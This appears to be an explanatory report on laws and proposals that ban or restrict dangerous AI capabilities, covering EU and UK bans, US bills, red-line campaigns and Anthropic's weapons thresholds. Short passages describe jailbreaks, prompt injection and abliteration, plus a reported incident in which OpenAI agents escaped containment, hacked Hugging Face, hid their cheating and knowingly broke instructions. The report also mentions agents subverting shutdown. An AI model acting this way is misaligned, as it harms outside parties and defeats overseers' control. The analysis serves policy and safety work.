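# Governing dangerous AI capabilities: prohibited lists, exemptions and compliance verification

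## What it means to restrict an AI capability

Restricting an AI capability means forbidding people to build, hold, supply or use an AI model that can do a particular thing, or requiring them to get permission first. Examples of such capabilities are breaking into a hospital's computers without human help and designing a new nerve agent. Most technology law restricts what people do with a tool. For example, a locksmith may own lock picks but may not use them to burgle a house. A capability restriction applies to the tool itself and can apply before anyone has misused it. The EU and the UK have already enacted a few narrow bans of this kind, while wider ones are still proposals.

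"Capability" here means anything a person could get a model to do with reasonable effort, whether or not anyone has tried. A model can therefore have capabilities that its developer does not know about, which is much of the reason governing dangerous capabilities is difficult.

### How developers make and release models

The models that worry regulators are mostly foundation models, which developers train on very broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The best known are large language models, the kind behind chatbots. In the first stage of training, software repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text and computer code. After each batch of predictions, it slightly adjusts a very large set of internal numbers, called the model weights, to make later predictions more accurate. Abilities such as translation and debugging develop as the predictions improve,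 without anyone programming them in. The developer then usually trains the model further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous ones.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can run the model, given suitable computers, and can alter it by fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by 24 researchers from universities, think tanks and AI companies, put the cost of building the most advanced models of the time at tens of millions of dollars and noted that running a finished one is vastly cheaper. Many more people can therefore afford to misuse such a model than to build one.

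A regulator's options after a model is released depend on where its weights are stored. Users of a hosted model send requests over the internet and get answers back, while the weights stay on the computers of the developer or a cloud company. Whoever runs the model can log requests, block some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so its developer gives up all of those powers on release, and nobody can recall the copies.

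A developer who wants to keep users from using a capability usually trains the model to refuse or puts a filter between the model and the user. These safeguards leave the capability in the weights. To an ordinary user, a model that refuses to write an attack program looks the same as one that can't, but the refusing model would still be illegal under a strict ban on the capability.

### Four things a rule can target

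Finding and exploiting software flaws is a good test case because the skill is useful to both attackers and defenders. A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner never intended, such as reading other people's records. An exploit is code that takes advantage of the flaw, and a patch is the repair. A model that writes and debugs code well can also hunt for flaws. As Anderljung and colleagues pointed out, this ability could help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers find and exploit them. A legislator concerned about the risk can choose among four quite different rules.

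A rule on the **capability** would forbid, say, any model that can find an unknown flaw in well-defended software and write a working exploit with no human help. The developer breaks the rule as soon as the model has the ability, even if the model sits unused on a company server. Somebody has to define the ability, set a threshold (the measured level at which it counts as prohibited) and run the tests. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), from the non-profits the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, offers sample wording that would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that can disrupt critical infrastructure. The abilities that count include finding and exploiting unknown flaws in a way that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This test depends on the state of the world's defences, so the same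 model could fall inside the ban one year and outside it the next. A capability rule also applies to a bank that wants a model to look for flaws in its own systems, unless the law exempts the bank.

A rule on **use** leaves the model legal but forbids using it to break into someone else's computer. A bank's security team can still use it on the bank's own computers. But police can usually enforce the rule only after the damage is done, and only if they can find the attacker. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), described a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions whose speed and nature suggested that AI tools had enabled it. Investigators were still looking for the cause.

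**Behaviour** is what a system does without a user asking for it. For example, an agent given an ordinary task inside a closed test environment might exploit a flaw to get out. The President of Finland and other leaders wrote in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that capable systems had recently circumvented testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. A behaviour rule would forbid releasing a system that tends to do such things. Testing for these tendencies requires more than the best-effort measurements used to test capability, because a model that is very good at writing exploits may never write one unprompted, and a less skilled model may keep trying and failing. Usage of the term varies, and the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* defines "behaviors" as what AI systems can do, which includes capabilities.

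Finally, a rule can target an **input**, something used to make the model. The usual choice is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Such a rule might require hacking tests for every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever the model can do. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that figure in 2023 as probably more than any model had used until then. They also warned against defining a rule's scope by compute alone, because good data and new algorithms can produce leading performance too. Compute is easier to measure than capability, but it is only a proxy, so a rule based on it will cover some harmless large models and miss some dangerous small ones.

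The rules take effect at very different stages. Developers plan the computing for a training run before it begins, so an input rule can stop a model from being built. A capability rule can be applied only once there is something to test, a behaviour rule only when the system runs, and a use rule normally only after someone has misused it. But the earlier a rule applies, the less closely it targets the harm. That is a reason to combine them, using compute to decide whose models need testing and the tests to determine whether the capability is present.

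### The case for acting early

Anderljung and colleagues made what is still a good case for restricting AI models themselves, rather than relying only on laws against hacking and similar acts. Their case rests on three problems with frontier AI, their term for highly capable foundation models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety.

Dangerous abilities can appear without warning. A model's overall error rate tends to fall smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills have sometimes improved abruptly, among them modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Some researchers doubt that these jumps are real. Even if they are right, abilities can still go unnoticed, because nobody can test a general-purpose model on every task it might be good at, and people keep discovering new abilities after release. Users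 found, for example, that asking a model to reason step by step made it markedly better at solving problems. Fine-tuning and access to tools such as a search engine can have a similar effect. A model that falls short of a hacking threshold in March may clear it in June, with no change to its weights, because someone has connected it to better software. Testers call drawing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and a result obtained with little elicitation is best read as a minimum.

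Misuse is also hard to prevent once a model is publicly available. People use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content such as an email, and an AI assistant that reads it may follow them and leak its user's data. Better safeguards help with some of this, but they help less when harm depends on context the developer never sees, which is often the case. For example, a request to find flaws in code looks the same whether it comes from the code's owner or a thief.

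Models can also spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied. Within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. Researchers at Stanford then fine-tuned LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model, for less than $600, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. Even without a leak, other groups commonly matched or beat newly announced results within one or two years. For example, an openly released equivalent of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, appeared after about two years. Models can be stolen too, even before their developers have released anything. According to the white paper, its examples are not necessarily typical, and some were harmless.

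These problems make one another worse. A developer releases a model without knowing all it can do, so the safeguards do not cover the unknown ability. By the time somebody discovers it, criminals or hostile governments beyond any regulator's reach have copies of the model. The paper concluded that regulation has to begin while a model is still in development. It called for safety standards, ways for regulators to see what developers are doing, and some means of compelling compliance, possibly licences.

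The evidence on spreading is the strongest because it rests on dated cases. The claim about sudden abilities was more of a forecast. The 2023 paper said that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities of the severe kind, so it was asking governments to act on a future danger. It also acknowledged that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI hinders good ones, and that open release makes the technology cheaper and lets academics examine large models, which helps the public hold developers to account. It admitted that its definition of frontier AI was too imprecise to put into a regulation. Several of the people who wrote it worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, companies that licensing would bind and that might also profit if it kept smaller rivals out. These points don't refute the argument for acting early, but they do affect how broad a ban should be.

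### The working parts of a regime

A legal regime that restricts AI capabilities has four parts. Each entry on the prohibited list must define a capability, state which acts are forbidden (building, holding, supplying or using it) and give any exceptions. Exemptions allow certain people to handle a prohibited capability under set conditions. Without them, the list would criminalize red-teamers, who attack a model to find its dangers before others do. Verification gathers evidence that lets an outsider justifiably believe that developers are following the rules. Enforcement is the power to act when they are not, by controlling the weights, cutting off access, imposing fines or ordering a shutdown. Detection lag, the time between a capability coming into existence and a regulator learning of it, weakens all four.

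### Red lines and the end-of-2026 deadline

Campaigners for an international version of such a regime use the term "red lines" for limits that no developer or state may cross. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a statement in Beijing that called for several red lines, including one restricting systems that can copy themselves or evolve without human oversight. At a summit in Seoul the same year, leading AI companies promised to set out thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated.

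The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. It asks governments to agree on international red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. The organisers leave the choice of red lines and their definitions to scientists and diplomats, but say a treaty should contain clear prohibitions, verification that auditors can check, and an independent body to oversee it. Their proposed next steps are more modest than the call itself. They would count it as progress if, by the end of 2026, the General Assembly took up a resolution inviting negotiations or a group of willing states launched talks on a treaty.

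The deadline is not being met. On 23 November 2026, with just over five weeks left, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to begin discussions on a framework for managing AI risks, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). He wanted the framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), so it would be ready in late 2027 at best.

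The autumn's declarations deal mostly with testing and reporting. The September call by the President of Finland and other leaders comes closest to the campaign's aims. It asks for mandatory testing before release, and for UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", so crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting rather than a ban. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 21 countries backed the text, but the United States and China did not. Neither country signed the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) either. Nine governments and nine companies signed that declaration on 9 November, and it has no list of prohibited capabilities. The developers that signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic, committed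 to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control and acknowledged the risk from "abliteration", a way of altering an open-weight model so that it stops refusing requests.

In September, Washington and Beijing agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). China's account of the talks referred to keeping AI "always under human control", the phrase Stan (2026) used as a headline. At their next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump rejected global regulation of AI while President Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump,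 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule would restrict how the two countries use AI but leave them free to build models with any capability they like.

Britain has the most definite plan, and it too extends past the deadline. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", for agreement during the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would have four guardrails: AI does what people want and they can step in when it goes wrong, developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can trust that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. None of the four specifies a capability that developers may not build. The UK's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models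 for the government, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December.

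## How a prohibited capability is written into law

None of the autumn's international declarations names a capability that developers may not build, but some laws and proposals do. The EU and the UK have passed bans aimed at AI that produces certain sexual images, and two American proposals would ban AI systems that are too powerful or too dangerous. All these laws and proposals combine the same few elements, and changing two or three words in one element can extend a ban from a few criminals to much of an industry.

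### The elements of an entry

Suppose a legislature is worried about AI tools for breaking into computers and drafts this rule: "No company may supply an AI system designed to break into computers, unless the system has safeguards that stop people from using it without the computer owner's permission."

This entry covers "an AI system". A model is the trained core of a product, while a system also includes the interface, the filters and any tools the developer has connected. Two systems built on the same model can let users do very different things, so a ban on systems may leave the underlying model legal.

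The prohibited capability is breaking into computers, and the words "designed to" tie it to the system through a test of purpose. A company breaks the rule only if it was aiming at the forbidden result. If the drafters had written "that can foreseeably be used to", the company would also be liable for results it should have foreseen. "Able to" would make the system illegal as soon as it had the ability, whatever anyone intended or expected.

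The prohibition also names a forbidden act, here "supply", so a company could still build the tool, keep it and use it internally. A ban on development would apply during training, a ban on possession would apply to anyone with a copy, and a ban on deployment would apply only once somebody used the tool. Drafters can also name internal use, which matters if a developer keeps its most capable model for its own staff.

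The safeguard clause takes some systems out of the ban even though the ability is still in their weights.

### The EU's bans on sexual imagery

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is the more detailed of the two enacted texts. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI from 2024, and adds two bans to Article 5, the Act's list of prohibited practices. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). A nudification app turns an ordinary photo of a clothed person into a realistic nude one.

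Both bans forbid "placing on the market", putting into service or using an AI system of the kind described. Point (ba) covers systems that produce realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. It uses the definition in a 2011 EU directive and makes an exception where national law allows a "without right" defence, as it may for police work.

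Read alone, those words would outlaw many general image generators, which could produce such pictures if nothing stopped them. A new paragraph 1a narrows the bans, and *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) separates its conditions for providers from those for deployers. A provider, meaning whoever puts a system on the market or into service, breaks the law if producing the material is "the intended purpose of the AI system". It also breaks the law if the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, "without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A deployer, meaning someone who uses a system professionally, breaks the law only by using it to make the material, so an architect whose rendering software produces a nude by accident has done nothing illegal.

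"Reproducible" presumably excludes an output that nobody can get twice. The paragraph also lists "capabilities", along with design, training and other features, as something that can make the output foreseeable. A system's capabilities are therefore part of the evidence against its provider, but having them is not the offence.

For ordinary image generators, compliance depends almost entirely on the safeguards. The regulation's recitals, which guide courts but create no duties, suggest cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and monitoring for abuse. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or that others report. It is a little unclear how effective the safeguards must be. Article 5 requires them to "reliably prevent" the material, while the recitals accept state-of-the-art measures that "prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood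 of it. A filter that stops 99 of every 100 bad requests might meet the softer wording, but it would be odd to call it reliable prevention on a service that gets a million such requests, where it would let through 10,000 pictures.

According to the recitals, the prohibition "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" needed to generate images and video. The EU has therefore banned supplying and using certain systems, identified partly by their capabilities, rather than banning a capability in the strict sense.

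The drafters also narrowed the subject matter of point (ba), which excludes cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, unidentifiable people, and edits that expose nothing more, such as changing the background of an existing nude photo. Medical simulations and apps for trying on clothes remain legal with consent.

For now, companies have to apply these phrases without finished guidance. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices do not cover the new bans. Draft guidelines for the new bans are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

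### The UK offence

The UK text is shorter and, within its narrow subject, much stricter. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to "make or adapt a thing" for use in "creating, or facilitating the creation of" child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. A "thing" includes a program, electronic information and a service, so the offence covers model weights on a laptop as well as a website, and the laptop's owner can be guilty without ever having run the model.

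Section 72 did not come into force when the Act received Royal Assent. The official text still marked it "prospective" in late July 2026, so prosecutors could not yet use it.

The government explained in a policy paper, *Crime and Policing Act 2026: child sexual abuse material factsheet* (2026), why it wanted the offence. Making, possessing or distributing abuse images was already a crime in the UK, even when AI had generated them. But offenders were taking off-the-shelf models, training them on abuse imagery or on the likeness of a particular child, and selling the resulting models, which were not themselves illegal, to other offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation, which tracks such material, found an anonymous web page that linked to models featuring the likenesses of 128 named victims.

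The thing must be "made or adapted for use for" producing the images, so the test is its purpose, not whether that use was foreseeable. There is no safeguard clause. Someone who received the thing unasked and did not keep it for an unreasonable time has a defence to possessing it. A possessor or supplier also has a defence if they did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect. Neither defence is available to the person who made it, though the Act has others for police, the intelligence agencies and the regulator Ofcom.

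The government promises in its factsheet that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", because it targets people who optimise models for abuse. The section itself contains neither the word "optimise" nor an exception for developers. Instead, the phrase "for use for" protects general developers. A company that built a model to illustrate children's books did not make it for producing abuse images, even if the model can produce them. The wording still seems to protect a company that learns offenders are using its model and keeps selling it unchanged, since its purpose in making the model has not changed, but a prosecutor might argue otherwise.

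### Two American proposals

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban far more. Under their published outline, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, nobody could "develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence. A system would count as superintelligence if it "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks". It would also count if it has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

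A system with the forbidden abilities is banned regardless of the developer's purpose or any safeguards. The phrase "can easily be modified" extends the ban to models whose refusals could be removed with a few hours of fine-tuning. Without that phrase, a developer could train a superintelligent model, add superficial refusals and argue that the finished product does not exhibit the forbidden abilities.

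The words "match or exceed" cause more trouble. The outline does not specify whether a system has to match an average adult or the best specialist in each field, or how many tasks make a broad range. A chatbot that translates, writes software and answers medical questions as well as a competent person arguably qualifies, in which case the ban would cover products now in everyday use. The sponsors' stated target is narrower. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office describes it as "machines humans cannot control". Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports the definition as a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability, with no mention of matching it. A generation of AI systems could match human ability without exceeding it, and the choice of wording would decide whether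 building them carries the bill's penalties of up to 20 years in prison.

The other half of the definition states the harm clearly but is hard to test, because a laboratory can't let a system try to disempower humanity to find out whether it could. "Undermining" a government is also much easier than overthrowing one, and a system that is good at generating political falsehoods might do it.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, published a different proposal, Hamza Chaudhry's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, on 4 December 2026. It would ban the "most dangerous" AI systems completely and make independent safety tests compulsory before a system is "used or deployed". The summary lists the dangers as cyberattacks, help with chemical and biological weapons, and evasion of human control. It does not define "most dangerous", the term that determines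 what the ban covers.

The institute's earlier wording was looser. *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025) called for a moratorium on developing future systems "with the potential to escape human control", including those able to improve or copy themselves. Almost any capable agent has some potential to escape. The 2026 proposal gives testers a role, so a regulator could at least start from test results.

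| | EU, Article 5 | UK, section 72 | Sanders and Casar | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | AI system | Any "thing", including programs, files and services | AI system | AI system |
| Capability | Realistic intimate images without consent; child sexual abuse material | Child sexual abuse images | Matching or exceeding humans broadly; disempowering humanity | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, evading control |
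| Test | Purpose, or foreseeable and reproducible output | Purpose | Ability, including after easy modification | Independent safety testing |
| Forbidden acts | Marketing, putting into service, using | Making, adapting, possessing, supplying, offering | Developing, deploying | Using or deploying untested systems; outright ban on the most dangerous |
| Do safeguards lift the ban? | Yes, unless the system is intended for the material | No | No | Not specified |

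### When a user changes the model

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general image model, and a man fine-tunes it on photographs of a colleague until it produces realistic nudes of her. The company did not intend this. Its position under EU law depends on whether the fine-tuning was a "significant technical modification", and the regulation does not define "significant" in terms of hours, money or skill. Training on thousands of pictures would seem to qualify. A court might well decide that loading a small add-on file someone else has trained, which takes minutes, does not.

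Under the recitals, the corrections a provider owes depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source. This is realistic, but it also means that a developer who gives up control of a model may have to correct less afterwards.

The man himself may fall outside Article 5, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional activity. If he does this at home for himself, he is probably not breaking the AI Act, though he may be breaking criminal law. If he sells the altered model, he becomes the provider of a system whose intended purpose is to produce the banned material. Section 72 of the UK Act would not apply, because the colleague is an adult. If the photographs showed a child, he would commit the UK offence by adapting the model, even before it produced an image.

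On the same facts, the Sanders-Casar formula would make the original company responsible, because its model "can easily be modified". Under both the EU and American wording, an ability that takes serious engineering to bring out does not count against the developer. But the American bill, unlike the EU rules, would not let a developer answer with safeguards. The developer would also have to predict what other people will find easy. A cheap new fine-tuning method published next year could make a legal model illegal without any act by its developer.

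### Models that never leave the developer

A ban on supply does not cover a model that only the developer's own staff use, but such a model can still harm outside companies. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. The agents tried to hide the cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were violating their supervisors' instructions.

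The EU AI Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", so a company that gives its own designers an image generator can come under the new bans. But the Act excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. A laboratory that trains a model able to produce the banned images, and only studies it, is therefore outside the bans in Article 5.

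The UK offence applies to making and possessing a model for generating child abuse images, even if the model is never released. This barely burdens honest developers, because they have no reason to build one. The phrase "develop or deploy" in the Sanders-Casar outline also covers work inside the company. The Future of Life Institute's testing rule, which uses the phrase "used or deployed", seems meant to cover internal use too, since "used" would otherwise add little.

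Banning development based on ability alone creates a practical problem, because a developer usually learns what a model can do by training and then testing it. Under the Sanders-Casar definition, a developer whose test reveals a prohibited ability has already broken the law, which discourages thorough testing. A fairer rule would require developers to stop, report and secure the model once tests reveal the ability, and would punish those who carry on or conceal the results. The outline partly does this by having a new federal agency monitor frontier systems throughout their lives and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.

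### The dual-use objection

Defenders need many of the abilities that attackers want. For example, a hospital could run a tool that searches its network for software flaws and writes exploits to prove that the flaws are real, so that it knows what to repair. A criminal gang could use the same tool to attack the hospital.

Each formula is hard to apply to this case. On the UK pattern, the law would ban a tool "made or adapted for use for" breaking into computers. The honest vendor did make its tool for breaking in, with permission, and a dishonest vendor will claim to have done the same. On the EU pattern, misuse is plainly foreseeable, so whether the tool was banned would depend on safeguards that stop the gang and let the hospital through, although their requests look alike. Sanders and Casar want their agency to supervise the removal of capabilities such as "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks".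 But breaking into a server takes the same skill with or without permission, so removing that skill would take it away from the hospital as well.

The EU's imagery ban offers a partial answer, because it also deals with a dual-use ability. Producing a realistic nude of a real person is lawful if that person has consented. Under the recitals, providers of systems intended for this should distribute them in a way that lets the provider reliably collect and demonstrate consent. A security tool could similarly require proof that the user controls the computer being tested. That is feasible for a live website, whose owner can post a code on it. It is much less useful for a program that thousands of companies run, since anyone can study a copy for flaws on their own computer.

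Another approach is to prohibit certain kinds of release. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has sample wording against the "uncontrolled release" of agents with strong hacking skills, which would still allow controlled release to hospitals, banks and security firms. Regulators would then have the difficult task of deciding who is a defender, but they can at least investigate a company, whereas studying a skill cannot show what it is for. This seems the most promising approach for hacking, though it works only while someone controls access to the weights.

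The objection is strong against a flat ban on having a dual-use capability, but weaker against conditions on releasing it. It hardly applies to the UK offence, because no ordinary business needs a model built to produce child abuse images, and the law can list the few officials and testers who must handle one.

### ITIF's case against a broad ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticized the Sanders-Casar bill the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, argued in a statement from ITIF (2026) that more capable AI could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He called these benefits "already tangible" and many of the worst risks speculative. Castro supported continuing safety research, testing and security work alongside development. He added that China would not stop just because America did,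 so a ban would give China an advantage without removing the risks.

Supporters can answer part of the argument about benefits, because the definition requires ability across a broad range of tasks. A specialised system for finding drugs would stay legal, provided it cannot easily be turned into something more general. This answer is weaker for the bill's other main provision, which would pause advanced AI development until the new agency has rules and a review process. General models that help scientists today would stop improving during the pause, and nobody can say in advance how long it would last.

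The sponsors answer the charge of speculation by pointing to events. Sanders's announcement cited the Hugging Face attack and company leaders' admissions that they do not fully understand what they are building. Cappelletti quotes two employees who endorse the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present path. These opinions carry some weight because they come from people close to the work, but they are still forecasts. The attack is better evidence because it shows that developers can lose control of agents well short of superintelligence, during an exercise meant to make them safer. That counts against relying on testing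 alone, but it doesn't show that a permanent ban is the right remedy.

The reply about China is the least convincing. Sanders and Casar would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. But the ban would bind American companies at once, while an agreement with China might take years or never come. Castro offers no evidence that China would refuse a mutual limit, which is a different question from whether it would follow an American one. His strongest point, made only in passing, is that the bill is a ban on "future advances". That description may be close to accurate, because the definition "match or exceed" is so loose.

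### What makes a red line workable

A developer has to be able to tell, before training or release, whether it would be breaking the law. "Made or adapted for use for" is a clear test, because people generally know what they are making something for. "Reasonably foreseeable" is tolerably clear, and finished guidelines should help. But a developer would struggle to tell whether a model has "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

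An outsider must also be able to check whether a system has the prohibited capability. To test an image generator, an investigator with legal permission can request the forbidden picture and look at the result. To test for human-level ability across many tasks, the regulator would have to choose the tasks, the humans and a passing score, and companies would dispute all of them. The Sanders-Casar outline lists "subverting shutdown commands" among its dangerous capabilities, and this would make a better red line than the outline's definition of superintelligence because a tester can give an agent a job, order it to shut down and see what happens. A list of such capabilities would miss some dangers, but a court could apply each entry.

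The duty also has to fall on someone who can carry it out. The provider of a hosted image generator can block a new way around its safeguards the day after someone reports it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this for copies people have already downloaded, so regulators have to enforce the ban before release or against the people who adapt the model.

Finally, the prohibition should apply some way before harm occurs. This is hard to reconcile with the other requirements, because the clearest evidence that a system can do something terrible is that it has done it. The UK offence is both early and clear because it bans the model before any image exists, but this works only because the purpose is so easy to condemn. For hacking or biology, drafters would need to identify an early warning capability that testers can measure and that honest users would not mind losing or needing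 a licence to keep.

### Why the narrow bans passed

A scandal prompted the European ban. AFP's *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) describes global outrage over nudes of real people made without their consent using Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* also mentions angry regulators and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament. According to Euronews (2026), no single law had prohibited such images, which the EU had treated mainly as a matter of content, privacy and transparency.

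Lawmakers disagreed about how to draft the ban. *EU lawmakers divided on how to curb sexual deepfakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in February the Greens and others wanted an outright prohibition, some centrist and left-wing members wanted a ban limited to non-consensual content, and centre-left members proposed duties for companies that provide generative AI. For content depicting adults, the final text limits the ban to non-consensual material, and it puts the companies' duties into the safeguard clause. A maker of general image software can therefore comply by adding filters, without withdrawing its product.

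The EU ban was also easier to pass because it was part of a package that companies had reasons to support. The package delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems and eased compliance for AI built into products such as medical devices. In the UK, the new offence harmed no lawful business, and it extended decades-old laws against abuse images, so Parliament could reuse their definitions and did not have to define AI.

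None of this helps a ban on superintelligence. Bills in the US and the UK seek one (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*), but the harm they address is mostly in the future and the companies affected are among the richest in the world. Cappelletti thinks the American bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. The bill is less than three months old, so its failure to pass so far proves little.

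A ban on AI hacking ability would fall somewhere between these cases. Hacking has real victims, and the ban could build on existing criminal laws, but banks and security firms would object to losing a tool they need. A ban on models deliberately adapted to help make biological weapons looks easier to pass, since it could copy the UK's purpose test almost word for word, but it would not cover general models that acquired the same ability by accident.

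## Thresholds, computing limits and catch-all clauses

If an entry covers only models developed for a dangerous purpose, it misses general models that become dangerous by accident. To cover those as well, a regulator can measure the dangerous ability and set a threshold. It can also use a proxy that is easier to determine, such as training compute or the developer's revenue, or add a catch-all clause, which covers unlisted things based on what they are for or what they do. AI companies use thresholds in their own safety policies, AI laws mostly use proxies, and the law on chemical weapons and drugs has used catch-all clauses for decades.

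### Anthropic's two weapons thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous models, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. The lower level, CB-1, covers existing types of weapons. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on one of the company's models, defines it as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches CB-2, which covers novel weapons, by "functionally replacing rare expert talent". Anthropic regards the need for this talent as the main obstacle to developing such weapons.

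CB-1 and CB-2 differ in the user as well as the weapon. CB-1 covers a graduate with no special training, while CB-2 covers a well-funded team that lacks only rare expertise.

Anthropic has placed its leading models of 2026 at CB-1 and none at CB-2, with varying confidence. It treated Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as CB-1 but called its decision against CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, which comes close to the description of CB-2. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 5 at CB-1 in July and Mythos 5.1 in August, the latter "with some uncertainty". The threshold for novel weapons also changed during the year, according to August's *Risk Report* (2026).

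The main weakness of the method is that a legal threshold of this kind would depend heavily on expert opinion, as November's Mythos 5.2 shows. Anthropic had teams work on difficult scientific tasks with the model, and graders estimated that reproducing the results without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic again decided against CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody outside Anthropic could tell what higher number would have changed it. An outside assessment of the previous model, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, found that most of the case against CB-2 rested on the model's poor judgement and weak ideas in exercises with human participants.

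This is tolerable while the threshold only determines which safeguards a company applies to its own product. If crossing CB-2 made a model illegal, the developer would have a strong incentive to resolve doubts in its own favour, and a court would want a numerical definition of "functionally replacing".

Other companies' thresholds are generally vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' safety policies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own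 rules. Governments can't simply copy better thresholds from industry proposals either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for a federal law specifies how it would override state laws in far more detail than it defines its thresholds.

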